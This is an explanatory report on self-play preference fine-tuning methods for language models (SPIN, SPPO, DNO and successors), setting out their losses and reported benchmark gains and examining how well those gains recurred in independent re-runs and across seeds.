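# How reported gains from self-play preference methods held up under independent evaluation

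## What are self-play preference methods, and what gains did their papers report?

Self-play preference methods train a language model on comparisons between answers, some or all of which the model wrote itself. The model answers a prompt, an outside signal picks the better of the answers being compared, and an update makes that answer more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. The best-known versions, SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), SPPO (self-play preference optimization) and DNO (direct Nash optimization), appeared in 2024. Their papers reported large gains for models of seven or eight billion parameters, which was small for a chatbot even then. For SPPO and DNO, the main evidence was a win rate, which is how often another language model, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to those of a reference model.

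The term self-play comes from board games. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, inspired SPIN, the method Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) present in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. Self-play for language models needs an outside source of judgments, because no rules determine which of two drafts of a wedding speech is better the way the rules of Go determine who won. The three methods differ most in where they get those judgments.

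### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Developers first pre-train a chat model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on example answers, raising the probability of each example (supervised fine-tuning). The examples show what a good answer looks like, but not which of two passable answers is better. Preference fine-tuning then adds this information by training the model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. A *preference oracle* decides which response is preferred. The oracle may be a person, a small model that only compares answers, or a large language model instructed to compare them.

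Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and write it as $\pi(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The *starting model* is the policy before self-play training begins, and every gain below is relative to it.

The older recipe trains a separate reward model, which gives each response a number $r(x,y)$. It usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their numbers:

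$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximize its average reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for diverging from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the supervised model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the reward model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation. The penalised objective has an exact solution, a policy that reweights the reference policy by reward:

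$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. When this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, $Z(x)$ drops out, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

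$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss falls to about 0.63 with $\beta$ at 0.1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it also falls when both responses become less likely but the loser's probability drops by a larger factor.

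The original form of DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. Iterative DPO runs it in rounds, or *iterations*. Each iteration samples new responses from the current policy (*on-policy* responses), has the oracle judge them, and updates the policy. This procedure already looks much like self-play, but the self-play papers added a different account of the goal.

### Why replace a score with a game

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme case, in which response a always beats b, b always beats c, and c always beats a. A majority vote among people with different tastes can produce such a cycle even when each voter is consistent. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adds a practical argument. It puts the accuracy of Bradley–Terry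 reward models at about 70% and cites evidence that models that compare two responses directly do clearly better.

Where preferences run in a cycle, "the best response" has no meaning, and game theory offers a substitute. Let two policies answer the same prompt and let the oracle pick the winner. Each player wants to maximise its chance of winning, and the solution is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

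This is the *Nash equilibrium policy*, which no other policy beats more than half the time. In the cyclic example, it gives a, b and c with equal probability. Against any fixed choice, it wins a third of the time, loses a third and gives the same answer in the remaining third. Counting those ties as half a win, its average win rate is one half.

The game is symmetric, so a single model can play both sides. A classic algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed in the 1990s shows how to improve it round by round:

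$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big)$$

The term $P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ is the chance that response $y$ beats a random response from the current policy, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The update raises the probability of responses that tend to beat the policy's usual output and lowers the probability of those that tend to lose to it. SPPO and DNO approximate this update with a neural network in different ways.

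Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, prove that SPPO approaches the equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ iterations, and DNO has a comparable guarantee. Both results apply to the average of all $T$ policies, and the SPPO theorem also assumes that the network can represent the ideal update at every round. The experiments run three to six iterations and keep a single policy, and Rosset and colleagues call deploying the average unrealistic. The theorems therefore give a reason to try these methods, but they do not establish that a particular trained model is near an equilibrium.

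### SPIN: the dataset's answer always wins

SPIN does without a preference oracle. It begins with a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, and it reuses the same fine-tuning data. For each prompt the current policy writes an answer $y'$. The dataset's answer $y$ then counts as the winner and the policy's own answer as the loser, with nobody comparing the two. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$$

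This choice of $\ell$ makes the formula the DPO loss, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, the winner fixed in advance, and the previous policy as the reference.

Chen and colleagues describe SPIN as a game between a main player, which tries to tell dataset answers from generated ones, and an opponent, which tries to write answers that pass for the dataset's. The opponent is the policy from the previous iteration. This is closer to a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates fakes and another tries to detect them, than to the preference game above. Chen and colleagues prove that the process reaches a fixed point when the policy's distribution matches the dataset's, and they acknowledge that the dataset therefore limits how good the model can get. Researchers customarily group SPIN with SPPO and DNO (Liu and colleagues classify all three as self-play learning), but SPIN's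 endpoint is perfect imitation of the dataset, and it uses no preference judgments.

For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues started with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of the open model Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on the UltraChat200k dialogue collection. They drew 50,000 prompts from that collection and ran four iterations, numbered 0 to 3. From iteration 1 onwards, they trained on the new pairs and those from the previous iteration, 100,000 in total. They made two passes over the data in each iteration.

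The winning answers in this experiment came from UltraChat dialogues, which Chen and colleagues say were generated by OpenAI's Turbo models, although the paper's theory describes the winning answers as human. SPIN as tested therefore trained a seven-billion-parameter model towards the output of a stronger one. This is legitimate, and the starting model had already seen the data, but "self-improvement" is a loose description because half of every training pair came from another model.

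### SPPO: regress on an estimated win rate

SPPO follows the game-theoretic formulation more closely. Its oracle is PairRM, a model with only 0.4 billion parameters that estimates the probability that one response to a prompt is better than another. These estimates need not be transitive, so PairRM can in principle represent the cyclic preferences that motivate the theory.

One iteration goes as follows. The current policy writes five responses to each prompt. PairRM compares them with one another, and the average of a response's winning probabilities serves as an estimate $\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ of its win rate against the policy. (A response also meets itself in this average, at one half.) Of the five, SPPO keeps the one PairRM scores highest and the one it scores lowest. For each of the two it then minimises

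$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\left(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2$$

The formula comes from taking the logarithm of the update rule above. This leaves an awkward normalising constant, which Wu and colleagues replace with $\eta/2$, giving the one half in the formula. A response's probability should rise if it wins more than half the time, fall if it wins less than half, and stay the same if it wins exactly half.

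Wu and colleagues stress how SPPO differs from DPO. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser, so it can fall when the loser's probability drops and the winner's barely changes. SPPO gives each response its own target, which requires raising the winner's probability as well as lowering the loser's. With clear-cut preferences and $\beta = 1/\eta$, its loss reduces to $(a - \tfrac12)^2 + (b + \tfrac12)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the winner's and the loser's log-probability ratios multiplied by $\beta$.

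A short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate will not come close to those targets. Wu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1,000, so a response with an estimated win rate of 0.6 has a target log-ratio of 100, which means multiplying its probability by roughly $10^{43}$. In practice, the loss probably pushes a response's probability up or down with a strength proportional to how far its win rate is from one half. This fits Wu and colleagues' remark that SPPO can be read as a variant of policy gradient, the standard technique of reinforcement learning.

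The experiments started from two finished chat models that had already been released, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which makes the gains more impressive than they would be from a raw checkpoint. Wu and colleagues took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection, and split them into three parts, one per iteration. They used no answers from GPT-4 or any other strong model, so the prompts and PairRM were the only outside sources of information. They also used PairRM's output on held-out prompts to choose the training settings.

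### DNO: GPT-4-Turbo as teacher and referee

DNO exists in two forms, and the experiments concern only the practical one. The exact algorithm takes two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ and computes the win rate of each against the current policy, $r_t(y_1)$ and $r_t(y_2)$. It turns the difference into a soft label $z = \sigma(r_t(y_1) - r_t(y_2))$ and fits the policy's implied preference $\hat z$ to that label with a cross-entropy loss:

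$$-z \log \hat z - (1-z)\log(1-\hat z), \qquad \hat z = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

Exact win rates can't be computed in practice because they would take endless queries to the oracle. Rosset and colleagues therefore keep only pairs in which one response is clearly better and set the label to 1. With the better response as $y_1$, the loss reduces to $-\log \hat z$, which is again the DPO loss, with the current policy as reference. But win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the exact label can never exceed $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73, even for a response that always wins against one that always loses. Rosset and colleagues address this mismatch by rescaling. A larger $\beta$ absorbs part of the difference, and filtering the pairs keeps the required $\beta$ from growing too large.

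In each iteration, the policy writes five responses per prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo, then among the strongest models available, writes a sixth, called the *gold response*. GPT-4-Turbo also acts as the oracle, rating the candidates side by side on a six-point scale for qualities such as correctness, expert knowledge and conciseness. A filter marks highly repetitive responses as losers. In each training pair, the winner must score 5 or 6, and the loser must score at least two points lower, or at least one point lower if the policy wrote the winner. Each new training set also includes pairs from earlier iterations, at most 30% from the last one and 15% from the one before, to keep the policy from returning to old faults.

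Rating candidates on a scale casts doubt on the game-theoretic rationale. If GPT-4-Turbo gives each of six candidates a number, the numbers rank them, so the data for that prompt cannot contain a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Rosset and colleagues call the procedure a best effort at a general preference model because the candidates share one context. But the training pairs still cannot reflect cyclic human preferences, which were the justification for moving from scores to games.

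The first iteration produced 30,700 new pairs in which GPT-4-Turbo's answer beat the policy's and 4,200 in which the policy's answer won. By the third iteration, the counts were 7,100 and 32,400. Rosset and colleagues consider this change central to the method because the policy learns from cases where it outdoes its teacher. It also means that, by GPT-4-Turbo's own ratings, a seven-billion-parameter model regularly wrote better answers than GPT-4-Turbo did.

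The starting model was Orca-2.5, which Microsoft researchers made by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on their own instruction data. The standard run used UltraFeedback prompts over three iterations. A larger run used about 600,000 prompts, ten times as many, over six iterations.

### The tests and the headline figures

The papers report most of their gains on four benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a model 805 general instructions, and GPT-4-Turbo compares each answer with one that GPT-4-Turbo wrote, so GPT-4-Turbo scores 50 by construction. The raw win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins. The length-controlled (LC) win rate uses a regression to estimate what that share would be if both answers were equally long. Arena-Hard works the same way with 500 harder, mostly technical queries, but compares the model's answers with those of a GPT-4 version from March 2023. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn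 questions in eight categories, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another answer.

The Open LLM Leaderboard (this report always means its first version) averages scores on six tests with fixed answers, so it needs no judge. The tests are ARC (school science), HellaSwag (picking the plausible continuation of a passage), MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), TruthfulQA (resisting popular falsehoods), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems).

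| Method | Starting model | Training signal | Test | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | zephyr-7b-sft-full | Dataset answer always beats the policy's own | Open LLM Leaderboard average | 58.14 to 63.16 (+5.02) |
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM win rates | AlpacaEval 2.0, LC | 17.11 to 28.53 (+11.42) |
| SPPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM win rates | AlpacaEval 2.0, LC | 22.92 to 38.77 (+15.85) |
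| DNO | Orca-2.5, one epoch | GPT-4-Turbo ratings and gold responses | AlpacaEval 2.0, LC | 10.76 to 22.59 (+11.83) |
| DNO, ten times the data | Orca-2.5, one epoch | GPT-4-Turbo ratings and gold responses | AlpacaEval 2.0, LC | 10.76 to 33.05 (+22.29) |

The SPIN row comes from the version in the ICML 2024 proceedings. More than half of that gain came in the first iteration. The four successive gains were 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points, as one would expect of a process converging on a fixed target. GSM8K and TruthfulQA contributed most. As a control, Chen and colleagues ran another epoch of plain fine-tuning on UltraChat200k, and the average fell to 57.23. DPO, trained from the same starting model on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4, reached 61.31. On MT-Bench, SPIN rose from 5.94 to 6.78 after three iterations. Of the three methods, SPIN has the headline result that depends least on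 a judge, since the leaderboard checks answers against a key.

The DNO abstract reports a 26-point gain, from 7% to 33%, but this compares the starting model's raw win rate (6.99) with the final model's length-controlled (LC) win rate (33.05). The gain is 22.29 points when both rates are length-controlled and 27.39 when both are raw, so the abstract overstates the LC gain by nearly four points and slightly understates the raw gain.

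The size of DNO's gain also depends on the baseline. DNO started from Orca-2.5 after one epoch, or one pass over its fine-tuning data. Two more epochs of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, without preference training, raised that model's LC win rate from 10.76 to 15.90. Measured from 15.90, the standard DNO run gained 6.69 points rather than 11.83. This comparison may be too harsh, since DNO might also have ended higher if it had started from the better checkpoint, and Rosset and colleagues do report the figures needed to make the comparison. But readers who see only the headline gain will credit self-play with some improvement that more supervised fine-tuning could have produced.

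SPPO's baselines are cleaner. Its gains also show up on Arena-Hard, where the Mistral model went from 12.6 to 23.3. Its MT-Bench score barely changed, going from 7.51 to 7.59 with a dip to 7.21 in between. The two benchmarks differ even more for the larger DNO run, whose LC win rate tripled while its MT-Bench score rose only from 6.88 to 6.97. The smaller DNO run gained little more than half as much in LC win rate but did much better on MT-Bench, finishing at 7.48. MT-Bench is noisy because it has only 80 questions, so Rosset and colleagues put more trust in AlpacaEval, which has 805. Still, one would expect a threefold improvement in general helpfulness to raise the MT-Bench score more.

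### Successors, and three separate questions

Other groups soon tried to improve on these results. Zhang and colleagues designed INPO (iterative Nash policy optimization) to avoid SPPO's estimate of each response's win rate, which they considered difficult to make accurately and requiring many oracle queries. Their loss uses only which of two responses won. It also keeps the policy close to both the reference model and the previous version of the policy. Starting from a supervised Llama-3-8B model with an LC win rate of 16.0, they reported an LC win rate of 42.6 and a score of 37.8 on Arena-Hard. *RSPO* (2025) adds explicit regularization to SPPO to guard against over-optimization, in which training keeps raising the oracle's score while quality by other measures stalls or falls. The reported LC win rates rise from 28.5 to 35.4 on Mistral-7B and from 38.77 to 43.66 on an eight-billion-parameter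 Llama model. Those two baselines match the figures that Wu and colleagues published, so RSPO's claimed improvement depends directly on those earlier results. MNPO and S-SPPO belong to the same family.

A reported gain can hold up in three senses: other people get the same result when they train or test the models, the score measures quality, and self-play caused the gain. A gain can hold up in one sense but not another. For example, others may reproduce a gain that comes mostly from longer answers, or a real improvement in quality may come entirely from the oracle rather than from self-play.

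Whether a gain recurs is the simplest thing to check, at least where the authors have released code or weights. A second group repeats the same recipe and test, but this shows only whether the original measurement was sound.

The reported gains are large enough to raise doubt about whether they reflect better quality. Wu and colleagues reported that their eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 38.8 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, ahead of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 35.3 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model of the same generation and almost nine times the size, at 34.4. Either three rounds of training against a 0.4-billion-parameter oracle had produced a better assistant than both, or the leaderboard was measuring something narrower than overall quality. Tests with fixed answers, other judges and human raters can help distinguish between these explanations.

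Testing whether self-play caused the gains requires removing only the game-derived part and keeping the same starting model, prompts, oracle and number of rounds. The SPPO paper contains nearly this comparison. The company Snorkel had already trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with three rounds of iterative DPO, using PairRM as the oracle. Wu and colleagues report an LC win rate of 26.39% for that model and 28.53% for SPPO. Ordinary iterative DPO had therefore achieved about nine of the eleven points that SPPO gained over the starting model.

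## Did the gains recur when other groups re-ran the methods?

Other groups have re-run SPIN, SPPO and DNO, and the trained model scored clearly higher than its starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0 in every case except one lightly tuned run of SPPO. Claims that one of these methods beats another are much less certain, because many of the reported margins are no larger than the difference expected between two training runs of the same method.

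Another group can check a published gain in three ways. It can download the trained model and score it again, which tests only the original measurement. It can run the official code from start to finish, which also tests the training but repeats any settings or mistakes the paper doesn't mention. Or it can write its own code from the paper, which tests whether the paper describes everything needed to reproduce the gain. A failed re-implementation is hard to interpret because the problem may be in the method, the description or the new code.

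Many baseline figures in this literature are copied from earlier papers. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists SPPO's published scores beside those of its own variant, and *RSPO* also takes many of its baseline scores from earlier papers. The same number in several papers may therefore come from a single training run. *RSPO* did re-score the released SPPO model on Arena-Hard, and it warns that the result may differ from the published one.

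Most people who re-run these methods are proposing a rival, so they have less reason to tune the older method than their own. For example, Zhang and colleagues searched over five values of INPO's main setting but report no such search for SPPO. The results for iterative DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 suggest how much this can matter. Wu and colleagues ran it as a baseline for SPPO and ended at an LC win rate of 22.30, while Snorkel, which was promoting its own model, reached 26.39. SPPO's lead over iterative DPO is thus 6.2 points by the first figure and 2.1 by the second. The two DPO runs may differ in other ways too, but a rival's low score for a method is weak evidence against it, whereas a high score is good evidence for it because the rival had nothing to gain from a strong baseline.

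### DNO on two other models

The fullest re-run is of DNO, by researchers with no rival method to promote. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, found no public code for DNO and no earlier independent re-implementation, so they wrote their own version from the DNO paper. All five work at Synopsys, which makes chip-design software. They ran the experiments in the second half of 2024 and published them in November 2026.

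One group ran three iterations of DNO on the UltraFeedback prompts, starting from two released chat models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. They used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4-Turbo, both to rate responses and to generate the gold responses.

The new version differs from the original in a few other details. Other models can also do the rating with the reworded prompt. Tsai and colleagues relaxed the two-point margin between winner and loser only when the policy beat GPT-4o, whereas Rosset and colleagues relaxed it for every winning answer from the policy. The new runs used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

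One full run took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once.

For evaluation they used the 805 AlpacaEval prompts with GPT-4o as judge. Each model faced two opponents, GPT-4o itself and the older GPT-4-0613.

| Model | LC / raw win rate against GPT-4o | LC / raw win rate against GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, start | 31.71 / 35.51 | 49.64 / 62.19 |
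| DNO, iteration 1 | 39.01 / 43.04 | 61.44 / 68.45 |
| DNO, iteration 2 | 41.57 / 44.66 | 64.87 / 71.37 |
| DNO, iteration 3 | 45.32 / 48.26 | 70.18 / 74.60 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, start | 6.77 / 5.47 | 18.40 / 18.66 |
| DNO, iteration 1 | 9.94 / 10.64 | 33.62 / 35.12 |
| DNO, iteration 2 | 13.62 / 13.45 | 38.67 / 40.17 |
| DNO, iteration 3 | 18.44 / 18.53 | 38.20 / 37.85 |

Against GPT-4o, both models improved in every iteration. The raw gains were 12.8 points for Llama and 13.1 for Mistral, which the choice of prompts cannot explain. The standard error of a raw win rate is at most 1.9 points, so the standard error of a difference between two models is at most about 2.7. Against GPT-4-0613, the Mistral model stopped improving after the second iteration. Tsai and colleagues had only single runs, so they could not tell whether the model had reached a ceiling or the last run was unlucky.

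Against GPT-4o, DNO also beat ordinary DPO trained on UltraFeedback's existing pairs. DPO's LC win rates were 37.02 for Llama and 7.05 for Mistral. The ordering depends partly on the opponent, since the DPO-trained Llama model had an LC win rate of 66.40 against GPT-4-0613, higher than DNO's after one or two iterations.

The trained Llama model scored above Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had an LC win rate of 41.40 against GPT-4o. SPPO had produced a similar result against an earlier 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Tsai and colleagues point out that SimPO, a method that trains on a fixed set of pairs, had also lifted an eight-billion-parameter Llama model above its 70-billion-parameter relative on AlpacaEval 2.0. A model can therefore overtake a larger one on this test without self-play.

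The Mistral gain of 11.67 LC points is close to the 11.83 that Rosset and colleagues reported only by coincidence, since they used a different starting model, opponent and judge. Changing the opponent alone raises the trained Llama model's score from 45.32 to 70.18, a larger difference than the whole gain from training.

The same percentage-point gain also changes the odds of winning (the win rate divided by the loss rate) by different factors, depending on the starting win rate. DNO multiplied Llama's odds against GPT-4o by 1.8 and Mistral's by 3.1, although Llama gained more percentage points. The original gain, from 10.76% to 22.59%, multiplied the odds by 2.4.

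The re-implementation confirms that the published description of DNO is enough to produce a large gain in judged win rate, and that the gain is not limited to Orca-2.5. It does not verify the original figures, and because GPT-4o was both teacher and judge, it is unclear how much of the gain reflects better quality.

Implementation details also affected the results. Tsai and colleagues trained three versions of full DNO from the same Llama model, with the same rating margin, annotator and judge. The main run reached a length-controlled win rate of 45.32 against GPT-4o, and the reference run for their component tests reached 43.90. A third version, with its own scripts for building pairs and a limit of 2,000 training steps per iteration, reached 37.72.

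The learning rate had an effect of similar size. Tsai and colleagues tried two values, $5\times10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-6}$, and the win rates against GPT-4-0613 differed by 5 to 10 points. The lower value was better in most of their DNO runs, but Rosset and colleagues had used the higher one for most of theirs. Copying the published rate would probably have lowered DNO's measured win rate by several points. The search may also have inflated the results slightly. Tsai and colleagues chose the rate after the first iteration, and they acknowledge that the choice is optimistic if they based it on the same test they report.

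### SPPO with the official code and without it

Zhang and colleagues followed SPPO's official repository when they ran it as a baseline for INPO. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO reached an LC win rate of 39.2, close to the published 38.77. Their gain was slightly smaller than the original, 14.4 points compared with 15.85, because they measured the starting model at 24.8 rather than 22.92. In the same run, the Arena-Hard score rose from 21.2 to 37.9. In a separate run from a supervised Llama-3-8B model with no earlier preference training, SPPO raised the LC win rate from 16.0 to 32.8.

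The agreement on Llama-3-8B-Instruct is less exact than it looks, because the two groups probably used different oracles. For their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues name an eight-billion-parameter preference model from the RLHFlow project, 20 times the size of PairRM. They name no other oracle in the appendix that reports the 39.2 figure. If they used the larger oracle there too, their run confirms that SPPO's training procedure produces a gain of the published size, but it does not test Wu and colleagues' more surprising claim that a 0.4-billion-parameter oracle is enough.

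*RSPO* comes closer to an exact repeat. It ran SPPO with the default settings, PairRM and the original Mistral starting model, and obtained LC win rates of 26.36, 28.38 and 29.17 over three iterations, compared with the published 24.79, 26.89 and 28.53. The re-run continued to a ninth iteration but never improved on the third. The results match closely, but the re-run was not independent, because two of *RSPO*'s six authors, Huizhuo Yuan and Quanquan Gu, also wrote the SPPO paper. *RSPO* does not re-measure the 38.77 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

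Tsai and colleagues got a very different result when they trained SPPO from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a baseline for DNO. The trained model's LC win rate against GPT-4o was 31.28, just below the starting model's 31.71. The drop was larger against GPT-4-0613, from 49.64 to 45.85. They tuned only the learning rate, choosing between the same two values as before, and drew no conclusion about SPPO from the run.

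They are right not to blame the method. Their run of online DPO, a close relative of iterative DPO, did even worse, ending at 29.92. Several groups have obtained large gains from methods of that kind. For example, Zhang and colleagues' iterative DPO run took Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 24.8 to 35.4. Since both methods that failed here have had good results elsewhere, the set-up is probably the cause.

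One reason SPPO might be sensitive to tuning is that training never comes close to the targets in its loss, so the learning rate and the number of steps largely determine how far the policy moves. Values that suit one model or batch size may do little for another, or make it worse. The official code comes with values that Wu and colleagues had already selected. Someone who starts from the formula has to find them again, and trying two learning rates is a very short search. The different starting models, judges and opponents could also explain part of the contrast, so it does not isolate the effect of tuning. Still, a developer can infer little from the success of the official code about how easily SPPO will work in a new code base.

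### SPIN with a different teacher

Both re-implementations of SPIN on AlpacaEval 2.0 changed the training method. Rosset and colleagues, who ran SPIN as a baseline for DNO, always used GPT-4-Turbo's answers, rather than the dataset's, as the preferred responses. Three iterations of this version, starting from Orca-2.5, raised the raw win rate from 6.99% to 16.13%, while DNO reached 24.97% from the same model.

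SPIN reached a length-controlled (LC) score of 16.18, and DNO reached 22.59. With two more epochs of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the same model reached 15.90, almost the same as with SPIN. The fine-tuning used different data, so the comparison is rough, but it makes SPIN's gain look modest.

Tsai and colleagues applied the same rule, always treating GPT-4o's answer as the winner. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct this way raised its LC win rate against GPT-4o from 31.71 to 35.17 and its raw win rate from 35.51 to 41.99. Full DNO in the same configuration had a much higher LC win rate (43.90) and about the same raw win rate (41.77). Both groups therefore found a real but smaller gain for SPIN, at least after correcting for length.

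These runs are better evidence about the rule that the teacher always wins than about SPIN as published. The rule makes more sense in the original setting, where the winning answers also define the goal of training. When a rating model is available, the rule discards information, because it marks the policy's answer as the loser even when the rating model scores that answer higher. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) and *SPACE* (2025), which both propose successors to SPIN, also re-ran it, but their evidence comes mainly from tests of mathematics, knowledge and other specific skills.

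Anyone repeating the original SPIN method has to check which version of the released files they are using. Chen and colleagues released the code in February 2024. On 4 April they announced that the datasets they had uploaded were incorrect and replaced them, without explaining in the notice what was wrong. They released the training scripts two days later. A re-run that used the earlier datasets would not have tested the published method.

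The starting model also changed, because Hugging Face's Alignment Handbook project, which supplied it, later updated both the training configuration and the checkpoint stored under the same name. This matters more for SPIN than for ordinary fine-tuning because SPIN's losing answers are supposed to come from the current policy, and the supplied datasets contain answers from the older checkpoint. Someone who combines those datasets with the newer checkpoint trains a model to move away from another model's answers. The repository's instructions for users of the newer model are therefore to specify the right version or generate fresh data.

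The supplied scripts also start each iteration from the checkpoint that Chen and colleagues released, unless the user changes a setting. Running all four unchanged therefore repeats each iteration separately, so an error in an early one cannot carry over into later ones as it would in a full run. The four scripts use the paper's settings, but the general configuration defaults to three passes over the data instead of the paper's two. Chen and colleagues also say that scores differ between versions of the evaluation software, though they expect the trend to stay the same.

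### How much two runs of the same method differ

Nearly all the figures so far come from single training runs. Repeating the same recipe with a new random seed would change the sampled answers and the order of the data, and so give a somewhat different score. AlpacaEval's standard errors don't include this variation, because they reflect only how precisely the test measures one finished model.

In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether the gains recur. They trained INPO from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations, each with 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and used an eight-billion-parameter reward model to supply the preferences. They did the same for XPO, an exploratory form of DPO, and for their own method, DENPO, which adds exploration to INPO. They ran INPO and DENPO at four step sizes each and XPO at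 one, for a total of nine trained configurations.

When Nan and colleagues ran INPO at its default step size, it reached an average LC win rate of 45.81 with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, up from 28.61 for the starting model. This 17.2-point gain is close to the 17.0 points that Zhang and colleagues reported from the same starting model. The recurrence is convincing because Nan and colleagues were proposing a rival method, although their prompts and oracle differed from the original ones.

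Papers also report different scores for the same model before any further training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with a version of GPT-4-Turbo as judge, Wu and colleagues give Llama-3-8B-Instruct an LC win rate of 22.92, Zhang and colleagues 24.8, and Nan and colleagues 28.61. Differences in the judge's version or in how the model generated its answers can therefore shift a score by nearly six points, which makes comparisons of final scores across papers unsafe.

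The three INPO runs at the default step size had a standard deviation of only 0.52 points under GPT-4-Turbo. Across the nine configurations, the standard deviation ranged from 0.52 to 2.11. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and this whole range is consistent with a single underlying value. Pooling the nine (averaging their squares and taking the root) gives $s \approx 1.4$ points. If two methods are equally good and each gets one run, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, or 2.0 points, and in about one case in twenty it will exceed

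$$1.96\,\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.9 \text{ points}$$

The spread may be larger or smaller for SPPO or DNO, so 3.9 points is only a rough estimate. Still, several claims of superiority are based on differences smaller than that.

| Claim | Starting model | LC win rates | Margin | Who trained the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO beats iterative DPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 28.53, 26.39 | 2.1 | Snorkel |
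| SPPO beats iterative DPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 39.2, 35.4 | 3.8 | Zhang and colleagues |
| INPO beats SPPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 41.8, 39.2 | 2.6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| INPO beats SPPO | Supervised Llama-3-8B | 42.6, 32.8 | 9.8 | Zhang and colleagues |
| RSPO beats SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 35.44, 28.53 | 6.9 | Wu and colleagues |
| RSPO beats SPPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.66, 38.77 | 4.9 | Wu and colleagues |
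| S-SPPO beats SPPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 47.46, 38.77 | 8.7 | Wu and colleagues |
| DENPO beats INPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 47.93, 45.81 | 2.1 | Nan and colleagues |

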